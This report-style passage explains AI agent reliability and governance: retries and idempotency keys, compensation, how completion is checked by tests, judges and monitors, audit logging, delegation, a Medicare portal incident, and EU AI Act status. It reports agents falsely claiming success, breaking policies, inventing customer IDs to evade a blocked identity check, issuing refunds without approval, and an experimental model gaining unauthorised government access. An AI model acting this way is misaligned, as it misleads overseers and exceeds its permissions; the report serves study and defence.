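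Waiting helps if the service guarantees a maximum delay. When late requests always arrived after 90 seconds, checking after two minutes gave the right result in 99% of runs. When the delay ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, waiting an hour gave the right result in 84%, and an average run took 50 simulated minutes.

A lookup that can miss a recent request may lead to more duplicate actions than having no lookup. The strong models duplicated 28% to 31% of actions when a lookup was available, compared with 13% when it wasn't. Without a lookup, they usually asked a simulated human operator, who knew the answer.

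Many network libraries automatically resend a failed request before reporting an error, so the model has no control over the retry. This is harmless when the request only reads data, but it can repeat an effect when the request changes something. When Li added such retries to the harness, the share of runs in which every required effect happened exactly once fell from 72% to 50%.

### Why the key must come from the task

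An operation is idempotent if repeating it has no further effect. Setting a customer's address is idempotent, but sending $45 usually isn't. To avoid sending the money twice, ordinary software attaches an idempotency key, an identifier that lets the service recognise a repeated request.

The service has to save the key and the effect together. *When AI Agents Commit* (2026) describes a design that puts both in one database transaction, so either both become permanent or neither does. A second request with the same key waits for the first to finish. If the first succeeded, the second gets a copy of its receipt. If the first failed, the second can run. The service rejects a request that reuses a key with different contents.

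Li tested how much this would help by giving four models a version of the sandbox in which every non-idempotent operation accepted a key. He also tested a guard, a small program in the harness that attaches keys where tools accept them and checks for an existing effect before a retry. The table shows the percentage of runs with a duplicate.

| What happened to the request | Original tools | Original tools with guard | Keys accepted everywhere | Keys everywhere with guard |
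|---|---|---|---|---|
| It ran, but the reply was lost | 9 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| It ran, but the server reported an error | 21 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| It arrived late | 61 | 68 | 9 | 7 |
| Half of a batch ran | 25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The network delivered it twice | 74 | 74 | 7 | 0 |

The guard alone was enough when a lookup could settle the matter. For late and repeated deliveries, the service itself had to accept keys.

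Most of the remaining duplicates occurred because the first request had carried no key. In tests with late requests, this was the case for 56 retries, and 68% of them produced a duplicate. Agents reused the original key in another 432 retries, none of which produced a duplicate. In two more, the agent had invented a new key, for instance by adding "-retry1" to the old one, and both produced duplicates.

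A conventional program normally resends a stored request, so the key stays the same. An agent may write the request again from scratch, especially after a compaction. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) computes each key from the agent's ID, the type of action, the request's contents and a time period. The key therefore changes if the model rewords the reason for a refund from "double charge" to "duplicate payment", or if the retry falls in the next time period. The provider would then treat the retry as a new refund.

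Li recommends that the harness fix one key for each intended action. The shop's harness could build it from the task and the order:

```
key = task ID + order number + action
    = "march-double-charges/1042/refund"
```

The key then stays the same however the model phrases the call. If the model changes the amount on the second attempt, a service that checks for mismatches returns an error instead of paying again.

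A model left to choose the key may choose the wrong one, a risk the harness can avoid by attaching the key itself. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) showed three OpenAI models a timed-out request with its valid key and, in some versions, a second, invalid key. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra always used the valid key. GPT-5.6 Luna used it in 39 of 40 decisions when the prompt called the invalid key an "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when the prompt called it a "Candidate recovery key". The second label is misleading, and the test covered only four software tasks, so these figures don't show how often such mistakes occur in practice.

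Keys also expire. The service in Liu and colleagues' test kept them for 24 hours. Once a key expires, a retry is safe only if there is proof that the original request ended without an effect and can't take effect later.

### Undoing an effect

When prevention fails, the remedy depends on the kind of effect. A reversible effect can be undone, as when an agent deletes a draft it has just created. A compensable effect can be made up for by a later action, often at a cost. An irreversible effect has neither remedy. In the example of a trip in *Atomix* (2026), the agent can get a refund for a flight hold and cancel a hotel for a fee, but it can't take back a confirmation email.

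In 1987, the computer scientists Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem described the saga, a way to organise compensation. A saga splits a long transaction into smaller ones and pairs them with compensating actions. If the third step fails, the system compensates for the second and then the first. Other people may see the intermediate results, and the original actions remain part of the history.

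*Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) treats compensation as a separate operation that needs permission and can fail or time out. To compensate for a second refund, the shop would have to charge the customer's card again. The bank might decline the charge, and a timeout would leave the shop unsure whether it had gone through, so retrying could charge the customer twice.

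System designers disagree about whether permission to take an action includes permission to compensate for it, which means offsetting its effects with a second action. In *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, a policy that allows an action under some condition also allows its compensation if the condition later stops being true. *Agent libOS* (2026) requires separate authorisation for the compensation. For payments, the stricter rule seems safer, because a manager who lets an agent issue refunds hasn't necessarily agreed to let it charge cards to reverse them.

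Restoring an agent's own state doesn't reverse its effects on the outside world. A harness can return the context and working files to an earlier checkpoint, but the payment provider still has a record of the refund the agent issued. The restored agent may then issue the refund again because it has no memory of the first one. AgentRewind, a checkpointing system that Li describes, avoids this by treating external calls as irreversible. After a rewind, it replays their recorded results from a log instead of sending the requests again.

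Several recent systems try to hold effects back until it is safe to release them. *Cordon* (2026) groups the steps of a task into a transaction, makes local changes in a recoverable form and queues external effects until the whole transaction passes validation. This works for an email, which can usually wait, but less well for a payment if the next step needs the provider's answer. Queueing also doesn't prevent the reply from getting lost after the request is sent.

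Zhu and colleagues tested recovery after such failures in simulated business tasks. Two small open-weight models could look up records, wait, retry, compensate or hand the task to a person, while a fixed check blocked unsafe actions. Given only evidence about the failure, the models reached a provably safe completion in 9 of 58 cases. When a planning program also recommended the next action, they reached one in 30 of 58. In a separate test without language models, the planner completed 28 of 37 cases, as did three simpler methods. The models may therefore have benefited from sound advice of any kind rather than from the planner's ability to look several steps ahead.

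The planner also had a complete list of the possible delays and outcomes, which a real payment provider is unlikely to supply. Li's experiments and those of Zhu and colleagues all used simulated services, so their results are good evidence about the logic of retries and recovery but weaker evidence about how often real services lose a reply or deliver a request late.

### One refund, paid twice

The shop's harness sends the $45 refund for order 1042 without an idempotency key. The provider commits the refund, but the reply gets lost. After 30 seconds, the harness's network library sends the same request again. The agent had checked the order before its call, but the library resends the request without involving the model, so the order isn't checked again.

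In Li's sandbox, a second refund of the same charge had no effect, but the shop's refund tool creates a new refund for every request. The provider would refuse to return more than the customer paid, but the customer paid $90 because of the double charge, so a second $45 refund is still within the limit.

This time the reply arrives, and the harness converts it into "Refunded $45.00 on order 1042." The model's context contains one call and one success, so the model moves on to the next order. The customer has received $90 and has paid nothing for the purchase. If the harness had sent the same key with both requests, the provider could have answered the second with the receipt from the first.

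## How can anyone tell whether the task was done?

After order 1042, the refund agent works through the rest of its list. Before it reports to the manager, someone or something should check the work. "Done" can mean four things: the required output exists, the outside world is in the right state, the agent kept to the constraints, or its report is true. Evidence for one of these claims doesn't show whether the others are true.

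Suppose the manager had also asked for a spreadsheet of all the refunds. For one order with a duplicate charge of $340, any one of the four claims can be false while the other three are true.

| What happens | Spreadsheet exists | Customer has one $340 refund | Constraint kept | Report is true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent pays with approval, never writes the spreadsheet, and admits it | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
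| The manager approves, the provider declines the refund, and the agent records and reports this | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| The agent pays without asking and reports a $340 refund | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| The agent pays with approval, the reply gets lost, and the agent reports a failure | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Most benchmarks score only the output or the final state. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) examined what this misses on τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks for an airline and a shop. GPT-5 checked three models' runs against the company's written policy and the data each agent had retrieved. Between 27% and 78% of the successful runs were "corrupt successes", in which the benchmark counted the task as solved but the agent had, for example, broken or misstated a policy or invented a detail. GPT-5 solved 58% of the retail tasks in all four of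 its attempts. With corrupt successes excluded, no model solved more than 24% of tasks in all four attempts. GPT-5 was also one of the three models tested, so it judged some of its own runs.

Such percentages also depend on which rules count. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older model, broke at least one rule in 48 of 58 runs that had perfect scores on τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. But the violations included writing to the user and calling a tool in the same message, which harms a customer much less than making an unapproved payment.

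An agent can also reach the right state without detecting that it has. In the simulated robot tests in *Done, But Not Sure* (2026), the model InternVL3.5-38B achieved the goal in 399 episodes but never reported completion in 201 of them. It mostly kept moving around instead.

### What each check reads

The kinds of check differ mainly in the evidence they use.

| Check | Evidence | Best at judging | Likely to miss |
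|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own review | Its context, plus anything it looks up again | Slips in the output | Facts and rules missing from the context |
| Tests | The output's behaviour on chosen inputs | Whether the output works in those cases | Other inputs, and how the agent did the work |
| Query of the environment | Current records, files or screens | The final state | Broken constraints that left no mark there |
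| Judge model | The trajectory | Whether the steps followed the rules | Effects that the trajectory doesn't show |
| Person | Any of these, plus knowledge of what the request meant | Intentions and unusual cases | Details, when there are many runs to read |

An agent's own review can be accurate if the agent gets a fresh look at the result. In *CodeActionBench* (2026), agents controlled a robot and used camera images, the robot's state and contact feedback to decide whether they had finished, without seeing an independent verifier's verdict. OpenAI's Astra was right in 54 of its 55 claims of success, and two set-ups with Anthropic's Opus were right in 36 of 37 and 30 of 34. These agents could look at the object they had moved, which an agent that only rereads its own notes can't do.

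Tests are easy to run and repeat, but any code that behaves correctly on the chosen inputs will pass. *Probe to Generate* (2026) gives an example from the web framework Django. A bug fix affected the function `escape()` and, downstream, `urlize()`, which processes web addresses. The developers' test checked only the output of `escape()`, so a fix that left out the necessary change to `urlize()` passed. *SWE-ABS* (2026) calls this a coverage gap when the tests never run the affected code. Even when tests do run the right code, a result that is only superficially correct can pass.

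*SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) measured how many incorrect fixes pass the tests in SWE-bench Verified. Claude Opus 4.8 produced fixes that passed the hidden tests for 85.0% of the 500 bugs. A model acting as an adversarial auditor then wrote new tests for each accepted fix. A new test counted against a fix only if the fix failed it and the developers' own solution passed it. The audit overturned 134 of the 425 accepted fixes (31.5%), which lowered the share of bugs counted as resolved to 58.2%.

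This may overstate the problem, since a fix can differ from the developers' solution in ways the bug report left open. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites two earlier estimates of 7.8% and 12.75%. They used other agents, methods and denominators, so the higher number doesn't prove that newer agents produce more bad fixes that pass.

Querying the environment checks the result directly. In *SCOUT* (2026), a judge for computer-use agents has to gather its own evidence from the screen or disk. Its prompt instructs it to accept a correct final state "regardless of how it got there or who did it." This prevents the judge from failing good work just because it didn't see it happen. It also makes the judge unsuitable for enforcing a rule like the manager's, which concerns how the agent reaches that state.

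### Judges and confident wording

A judge model that reads a trajectory also reads the agent's account of its work. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) tests whether that account misleads judges. Advani collected 9,876 runs by eight model families from the public τ²-bench leaderboard. In 616 of the 1,730 failed runs, the agent's last message claimed an action that hadn't happened, such as a $686 refund that the database had no record of. Advani calls this false success. In another 753 failed runs, the agent admitted that it couldn't finish or handed the customer to someone else, and the remaining 361 were ambiguous.

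False successes, in which an agent reports success on a task it failed, made up 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 and 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. Qwen3-Max-Thinking's written reasoning tended to contain arguments for why an action should have worked rather than checks that it had. Advani labeled the messages by searching for typical phrases. When he reviewed 200 of them by hand, he agreed with 91.5% of the labels.

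He then gave five judge models a sample of 295 runs. Each judge's score was the chance that it would rate a random false success as more likely to have failed than a random real success, so guessing would score 0.5. The best score was 0.64, from Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the agent's last message removed. With that message left in, it scored 0.58. It did no better when given the full task specification, scoring 0.63. Regardless of the outcome, three of the judges rated runs with confident phrases such as "successfully" 0.27 to 0.36 points more complete, on a scale from 0 to 1, than runs in which the agent admitted failure.

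All of these judges date from 2025 or earlier, so current models may do better. Advani also tested three of the judges on AppWorld, a collection of tasks in simulated personal apps, where they scored between 0.27 and 0.54. Those scores are weaker evidence because every run in the sample had failed, and the score measured whether judges could separate runs that falsely claimed success from runs that admitted failure. A judge that correctly rated every run as failed could still score 0.5 or less.

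A simple classifier that Advani trained on the wording of runs with known outcomes did much better than the judges on τ²-bench. When it could flag 10% of runs for a person to review, it found 72% of the false successes, while the best judge found 13%. But half of its alarms were wrong, and it lost much of its accuracy when he trained it on airline tasks and tested it on retail ones, or the reverse. It can help a shop decide which runs to inspect, but because it reads only text, it can't confirm that a customer received any money.

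False success accounted for almost half of the failures in the airline and retail tasks, but only 3% in the telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the state independently. The telecom tasks also differ in other ways and produced only 15 false successes, so this doesn't prove that the customer's access caused the difference.

Judges have weaknesses besides trusting confident wording. *BabelJudge* (2026) lists preferring the longer of two trajectories, overlooking calls to tools that don't exist, and overlooking wrong arguments. For example, a judge could read a refund for order 1024 and not notice that it should have been for order 1042.

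### Judging one step at a time

A verdict on the whole run doesn't show which step went wrong. *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can judge individual steps. It uses 1,000 runs by five models on four kinds of task: questions that need several facts, web research, tool use over several turns, and customer service. Two trained people labelled each of the 8,509 steps as correct and useful (+1), neutral or exploratory (0), or wrong or harmful (−1). After an error, every later step that depended on it also counted as −1 until the agent corrected the mistake.

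The neutral label matters because agents often have to explore. A search that finds nothing may be reasonable even though it does not advance the task. Models were worst at recognising neutral steps and often labelled them as correct.

Of the 20 models tested as judges, Gemini 3 Flash with extended reasoning did best. It agreed with the human labels on 81.6% of steps, but it correctly identified the first error, or the absence of any error, in only 65.8% of trajectories. Even this model was biased towards calling steps correct. The first error matters most to someone repairing the system, because it may have caused the later ones.

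Some of the disagreement reflects real ambiguity. The two people, who could consult suggestions from three models, agreed on 89.1% of steps. Other people labelled 100 of the trajectories without suggestions and agreed with the original labels on 84.1% of steps. The best model was close to human agreement on single steps, although the samples differ.

Step labels and outcomes measure different things. In the customer-service tasks, 8.0% of the steps in successful runs were wrong, and 47.3% of those in failed runs were correct. Judging both can therefore help. In one test on web research, a judge chose the best of eight attempts at each task. It chose correctly on 56.6% of tasks when it considered only the predicted outcome and on 64.2% when it also considered the steps. A perfect judge would have reached 77.4%.

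### How much a second checker adds

Suppose 70% of an agent's runs succeed. A checker accepts 95% of the good runs and 30% of the bad ones.

```
good runs accepted:  0.70 × 0.95 = 0.665
bad runs accepted:   0.30 × 0.30 = 0.090

bad share of accepted runs = 0.090 / (0.665 + 0.090) = 11.9%
```

The checker reduces the share of bad runs from 30% of all runs to 11.9% of accepted runs. The reliability of an accepted run also depends on how hard the work is. If only 30% of runs succeeded, the same checker would accept 285 good runs and 210 bad ones out of every 1,000, so 42.4% of the accepted runs would be bad.

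Now add a second checker with the same error rates and accept a run only if both approve. If the two make their mistakes independently, the result is much better:

```
good runs accepted:  0.70 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.632
bad runs accepted:   0.30 × 0.30 × 0.30 = 0.027

bad share of accepted runs = 0.027 / (0.632 + 0.027) = 4.1%
```

But adding the second checker also raises the share of good runs that fail the check from 5% to nearly 10%. If the second checker makes exactly the same mistakes as the first, it accepts the same runs, 11.9% of which are still bad, and the shop would pay for the second check without any benefit.

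Two checkers are independent in this calculation if a bad run that fools one is no more likely than other bad runs to fool the other. Using models from different companies doesn't ensure this. Advani tested judges from several companies, and confident wording influenced all three for which he measured the effect. Judges that read the same misleading trajectory will tend to accept the same bad runs. A checker needs evidence that the worker did not supply, such as the payment provider's records, and it also needs its own statement of what the task required.

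### What formal verification can prove

Formal verification proves mathematically that a program or plan satisfies a specification, which is a precise statement of the required behaviour. Unlike tests, which sample inputs, a proof covers every input the specification allows, including those that no tester thought of, but it does not cover requirements that the specification leaves out.

Ma and colleagues tested whether it helps to have the worker write its own specification. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote one for each bug and checked its solution against it with one of three verification systems. Its solutions passed the hidden tests for 83.8% to 85.6% of bugs, depending on the system, compared with 85.0% without a specification. When the researchers supplied a correct specification, the pass rate was 94.0% to 96.2%. Part of this gain came from learning which functions to change, but the specification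 added an average of 6.9 points beyond that.

In a separate test of specification writing, auditors accepted only 56% of the model's specifications on average. The most common fault was covering too little of the required behaviour. A solution can satisfy such a specification and still leave the bug unfixed. The correct specifications came from a process that had access to the developers' solution and tests, which nobody has for a new task.

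*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing safe behaviour in agents. The methods it covers differ in when they apply and what they apply to.

| Method | What it can establish | Where it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Runtime monitor | The next action, or a short sequence, obeys a rule | Actions the agent hasn't chosen yet |
| Static check of a workflow | Every path through a fixed workflow obeys a rule | Plans the agent makes during the run |
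| Model checking | A formal model of the plan obeys a rule in every state it can reach | Plans with too many possible states, or an inaccurate model |
| Theorem proving | A program or policy meets its specification | Anything the specification omits |

Some of these methods are already practical for narrow questions. One static checker took less than a second on workflows with up to 5,000 nodes. Of the 18 workflows in its test, 55% failed a policy that required a human approval step. Dantas and colleagues consider runtime monitoring the most mature approach to enforcement. One such system, Agent-C, steers the model towards a permitted tool call as the model writes it. This raised GPT-5's compliance with the rules from 83.7% to 100% and slightly raised its task score.

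Blocking unsafe actions doesn't always lead to a task being done correctly, though. In another study, a monitor stopped up to 94% of unsafe actions by two open-weight models on τ-bench, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. After a block, the agents tried other unsafe actions, such as inventing customer IDs to get past an identity check.

Existing verified systems handle plans of about 5 to 30 actions. The refund run needs at least 100, since each of the 50 orders takes at least one lookup and one payment. Translating ordinary language into a formal specification is also unreliable. When GPT-4o, a model from 2024, translated planning problems into a formal language, 96.1% of its translations had valid syntax but only 24.8% had the right meaning. The best fine-tuned model reached 34.2%. If the specification is wrong, an unsafe plan can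 pass verification.

Dantas and colleagues gave seven of their nine main findings the lowest certainty rating because most rest on one or two studies in narrow settings. When they repeated their search in September, they found at least ten eligible studies that the first search had missed. The limits in the table follow from how the methods work, so they are more reliable than the percentages.

For the shop, a monitor could reliably enforce the rule "no refund over $200 without a recorded approval." It couldn't prove that the agent had found every double-charged order, because that depends on whether the search results were complete.

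### The refund check that passes

The refund agent does check its work before it reports. It reopens its saved list and queries the payment provider about each order:

```
for each order in march_orders.csv:
    does the provider have a refund for this order?

result: yes for 50 of 50
```

The answers come from the provider, so the agent is using evidence from outside its context. But it checks only the orders its own search returned, so it can't detect the ten missing ones. Order 1042 passes with two refunds because the agent tests only whether a refund exists. The agent doesn't look for the manager's approvals because the $200 rule is no longer in its context.

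A second agent that repeated this check with the same list would also get 50 of 50. A checker that instead requested all the shop's March charges from the provider would find 60 double-charged orders, ten with no refund and one, order 1042, with two. Those 11 are among the 15 mishandled orders. The other four are large refunds that the agent issued without asking the manager, and the provider has no record of whether she agreed to them. The checker could find these four by reading the full trace, which still contains her original message and shows that the agent never asked her. The trace alone would not reveal the other 11, because it contains only one refund call for order 1042 and no mention of the ten missing orders.

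## Who answers for the system, and on what records?

The full trace of the refund run shows that the agent issued four large refunds without asking the manager, but someone has to be responsible for reading it. Assigning that job is part of governance. Unlike authority, which determines whether a particular refund may go ahead, governance determines who sets the $200 limit, who reviews it, who finds out when it fails, and who can stop the agent.

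### The tasks

An organisation first has to name an owner who answers for the agent and can switch it off. At Services Australia, the agency that runs the public health insurance scheme Medicare, a general manager is the accountable official for its use of AI and oversees high-risk uses, according to the agency's *Automation and Artificial Intelligence Transparency Statement*.

The owner then approves particular uses and sets limits for them. A shop might let an agent correct double charges but not decide disputed returns. Under guidance from Australia's Digital Transformation Agency, the amount of human oversight depends on the action. People approve sensitive actions, such as payments, before the agent takes them. They can supervise other work as it happens, with the power to pause it, and check the rest through periodic audits and samples.

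Once the agent is running, someone has to keep its records, and someone has to audit them, preferably a person who didn't build the system. The shop should decide in advance who stops the agent in an incident, who tells the affected customers, and how soon. After an incident, the owner revises the rules. For the refund run, that would mean moving the $200 limit into the harness and requiring a second count of the double charges.

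In a small organization, one person may do nearly all of these tasks. Each task still needs a named owner, because it is easy to leave to someone else.

### What a usable record contains

An auditor of the refund run would need six kinds of information.

| Item | In the refund run | What an auditor can't establish without it |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The manager's two sentences | Whether the large refunds broke a rule |
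| Model and harness version | The model that wrote the summary, and the software and settings around it | Whether a later version still has the fault |
| Inputs at each step | The 50 rows, and the summary without the $200 rule | Whether the model ignored the rule or never received it |
| Permission decisions | The $340 call passed a check of tool name and format | Whether a limit was missing, misapplied or overridden by a person |
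| Effects | The provider's records, with two refunds for order 1042 | How much money moved |
| Checks | A query about the 50 saved orders | What "50 of 50" covered |

Many logs hold less than this. *Governance Architecture for Autonomous Agent Systems* (Ge, 2026) proposes a log of every tool call with its arguments, return value, time and the identity of the agent. For the refund run, that log would show four large refunds but neither the manager's rule nor the summary that left it out, so an auditor might see nothing wrong. It would also miss the second refund for order 1042, so the shop has to add the payment provider's records.

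The agent must also be unable to alter the log. Ge examined the code of OpenClaw, an open-source agent system, as of March 2026 and found that it kept its logs in an ordinary folder, where a compromised agent could overwrite or delete them. Ge recommends an append-only store, which accepts new entries but no changes to old ones. This protects the entries the harness writes, but a permission decision the harness never recorded will still be missing.

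### Tracing an action through several agents

When agents delegate work, the record also has to connect each action to the person who authorised the task. Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), in *Delegation Without Trust*, test whether current systems could do this if an attacker controlled everything a model wrote. They set eight requirements:

- Every agent's authority traces back to a person's grant.
- Authority can only narrow at each handoff.
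- A credential works only for the program that received it.
- Credentials expire quickly.
- Keys change regularly.
- Revoking authority takes effect promptly everywhere.
- A tamper-evident log links each privileged action to its chain of delegation.
- Software outside the model makes the permission decisions.

LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, three widely used toolkits for building agents, met none of these by default. Dantuluri and Sundi ran a scripted agent in LangGraph and inspected the code of the other two. They also read the authorisation rules of the Model Context Protocol. Those rules provide short-lived credentials and partly meet five other requirements, but they don't narrow authority at each handoff. One of the paper's tables marks the protocol's coverage of audit as absent, while another marks it as partial.

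The toolkits aren't presented as authorisation systems, and developers can add the missing parts. Without those parts, if a subagent issued a bad refund, the shop might not be able to tell which agent gave it the task or whether any person had allowed that. None of the nine standards that Dantuluri and Sundi reviewed covers all eight requirements, so a developer has to combine several.

Dantuluri and Sundi also built a broker, a program that stands between agents and tools, and simulated 2,000 delegations. A compromised subagent could take any of 8,100 actions when agents passed along one broad credential, but only 1.5 on average with the broker, exactly those in its assigned task. These results follow largely from the design, and the tests involved no language model. Dantuluri and Sundi also work for a company that sells a product of this kind. Their finding about missing defaults is stronger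 evidence because Mellafe Zuvic's separate audit reached a similar conclusion about LangGraph.

### The Medicare portal case

A 2026 incident in Australia shows what can happen when records exist but nobody is responsible for acting on them promptly. On 18 June (19 June in Australia), an experimental OpenAI model gained unauthorised access to Medicare's statistics portal. OpenAI had given it a research task about spending on medicines for skin conditions. The portal holds aggregate statistics and is separate from the systems for individual claims. According to Anews' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026), OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patient records.

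The Australian government later released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the incident. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses them to reconstruct the sequence of events.

| Stage | Dates in Australia | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Access to discovery by OpenAI | 19 June to 12 August at the latest | Up to 54 days |
| Discovery to OpenAI's email | 12 August or earlier to 10 September | At least 29 days |
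| Email to first reading by Services Australia | 10 to 11 September | About 36 hours |
| First reading to confirmation of the weakness | 11 to 15 September | 4 days |
| Email to notice reaching the prime minister's office | From 10 September | 9 days |
| Email to public announcement | 10 to 24 September | 14 days |

**Detection.** OpenAI had records of the run but looked through them only after its agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, in July. Anthropic found its own incidents by reviewing logs of more than 141,000 test runs after OpenAI's disclosure, according to The Nightly's *Anthropic's Claude AI model hacked three companies during safety testing*. At a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, accepted that Services Australia might never have noticed the access.

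Searching old records on a large scale is expensive. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day to review about 50 petabytes of data, using its own models for much of the reading. The review goes back to November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). By the hearing, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents.

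**Notice.** Kwon said OpenAI had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts. The notice was still inaccurate. In its email of 10 September, OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, but later that month it said publicly that the model had. OpenAI could have sent a partial warning in August and corrected it as the review went on, which Kwon told the hearing would have been better.

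The email also went to an address that Services Australia keeps for security tips from the public, which staff checked once a day. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'* reports that, according to Kwon, employees had treated the incident as a technical matter and wanted to contact technical counterparts. So OpenAI had notified the agency, but not the people in government who could coordinate a response.

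**Responsibility.** OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), and Kwon apologised again at the hearing. Services Australia's accountable official was responsible for the AI that the agency itself used. This agent belonged to a company on another continent, and the notice became the cybersecurity team's responsibility. An organisation's list of its own AI systems doesn't establish who deals with systems run by others.

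The legal consequences have been small so far. The Australian Federal Police said in November that it had received no formal report of a crime and had not opened an investigation, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the incident was unacceptable but its direct implications were minor.

Legislation to require prompt notice is now planned, and OpenAI supports the idea. A deadline alone may not achieve much, judging by Services Australia's record on data breaches. Federal auditors examined 165 breaches that the agency had reported to the privacy regulator over seven financial years. In 117 cases, it reported the breach at least 50 days after learning of it, according to iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure*. An internal audit in 2023 had already found that the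 agency was missing a 30-day legal limit for assessing breaches.

### What is binding in December 2026

The European Union's AI Act is binding law, but its main duties on logging and human oversight don't apply yet because an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them. These duties cover high-risk systems, a legal category for uses such as recruitment, credit assessment and law enforcement. As adopted in 2024, the Act requires these systems to log events automatically and to allow people to oversee and interrupt them. It also requires companies to keep the logs for at least six months.

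| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Relevance to agents |
|---|---|---|
| EU bans on certain practices | Binding since February 2025, with two additions on 2 December 2026 | An agent may not carry out banned uses such as social scoring |
| EU staff training duty | Binding | Organisations must support AI literacy among staff who operate the systems |
| EU transparency duties | Binding since 2 August 2026 | People must be able to tell that they are dealing with an AI system |
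| EU duties on general-purpose models | Binding since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 | They fall on the company that provides the model |
| EU logging and oversight duties for high-risk systems | Adopted; apply from 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products | Logs, human oversight and the ability to intervene |
| Australian incident reporting and AI safety regulator | Planned; bill due in 2027 | AI companies would have to report incidents and allow independent checks |
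| Australian guidance on agentic AI | Guidance, not legislation | Approval points, audit and rollback for government agencies |

The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that the new dates are fixed regardless of when technical standards appear. A high-risk system already on the market before its date generally falls under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Public authorities are treated separately. Companies that replace an agent's model or harness will therefore need version records to show whether its design has changed significantly.

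National authorities received their powers to enforce the EU AI Act on 2 August 2026, but each can use them only once its member state has set it up, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026). The European AI Office alone supervises certain systems built on general-purpose models. It can demand information, carry out inspections and impose continuing penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

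The shop's agent probably wouldn't be a high-risk system, since refunds aren't among the listed uses. In that case, the Act's logging rules wouldn't apply to its traces, even after 2027. If the shop offered customers a chatbot under its own brand in the EU, it would have to tell them they were dealing with an AI system. That duty wouldn't help the 15 customers whose refunds went wrong, and the shop would have to decide for itself what to record.

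The Australian government has accepted all 18 recommendations of a review that followed the Medicare incident. One is to consider a "failure to prevent" offence for companies that don't take reasonable steps to stop their models from doing harm. None of these proposals is law yet, and the government has not published the full review.

### Built-in controls and the people behind them

An agent can issue dozens of refunds before anyone reads the first, so some rules have to apply while it is running. Ge argues that limits based on law or contracts should be built into the system's structure, because a more capable model can't replace them. Such controls can be fast. Dantuluri and Sundi's broker took about 2.6 microseconds per decision, and in Ge's prototype, everything except the model reviewer added about 18 milliseconds.

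OpenAI's later experience also supports live controls. Kwon told the hearing that the company now monitors its training runs in real time, with an alarm for unintended use of the internet. He said this had allowed it to notify the state government of New South Wales of another incident within 48 hours. The Medicare notice had come 83 days after the access. The 48-hour figure is the company's own, and the company had also changed its policy on when to notify, so monitoring alone doesn't explain the faster notice.

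Critics of a purely technical approach argue that controls add little unless a capable person is responsible for them. Prins Ralson, head of the Australian Computer Society, asked about the government's plans, "Where are those people in the plan?" The Medicare timeline supports his point. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, and no monitor could have shortened the next four weeks, because people were deciding what to report.

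Ge's results are another reason to take the objection seriously. If 1% of tool calls were malicious, only 22.7% of the calls that the best locally run reviewer blocked would be real attacks. The rest would be legitimate work that somebody would have to release. If nobody had time for that, the shop would probably switch the reviewer off.

The objection is weaker for limits that need no judgement, such as a $200 ceiling in the harness, which works even with nobody watching. But people still have to set the ceiling and answer the requests it sends on.

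The shop had assigned neither job. A contractor connected the agent and chose a payment credential with no limit, and the manager assumed the agent would follow her instructions. The harness saved the full trace, but nobody was responsible for reading it or comparing it with the payment provider's records.

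## How do errors and omissions add up between request and effect?

The shop's agent mishandled 15 of 60 orders, although almost every step it took was reasonable. The usual explanation for failures in long tasks is that small error rates compound. Suppose each step succeeds with probability p, no step affects the chances of another, and nobody ever repairs a mistake. The chance that n steps all succeed is then p multiplied by itself n times, or p^n. Solving for n gives the number of steps at which the chance of a flawless run has fallen to s:

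```
p^n = s
n × ln p = ln s
n = ln s / ln p
```

| Success per step | Steps until half of runs have failed | Steps until 20% of runs have failed | Flawless runs of 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 14 | 4 | 0.6% |
| 99% | 69 | 22 | 37% |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 | 90% |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 | 99% |

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) uses this formula to argue that small gains in accuracy matter more than they seem to. Raising accuracy from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one percentage point to the score on a single-step test, but it lets the agent complete runs ten times as long.

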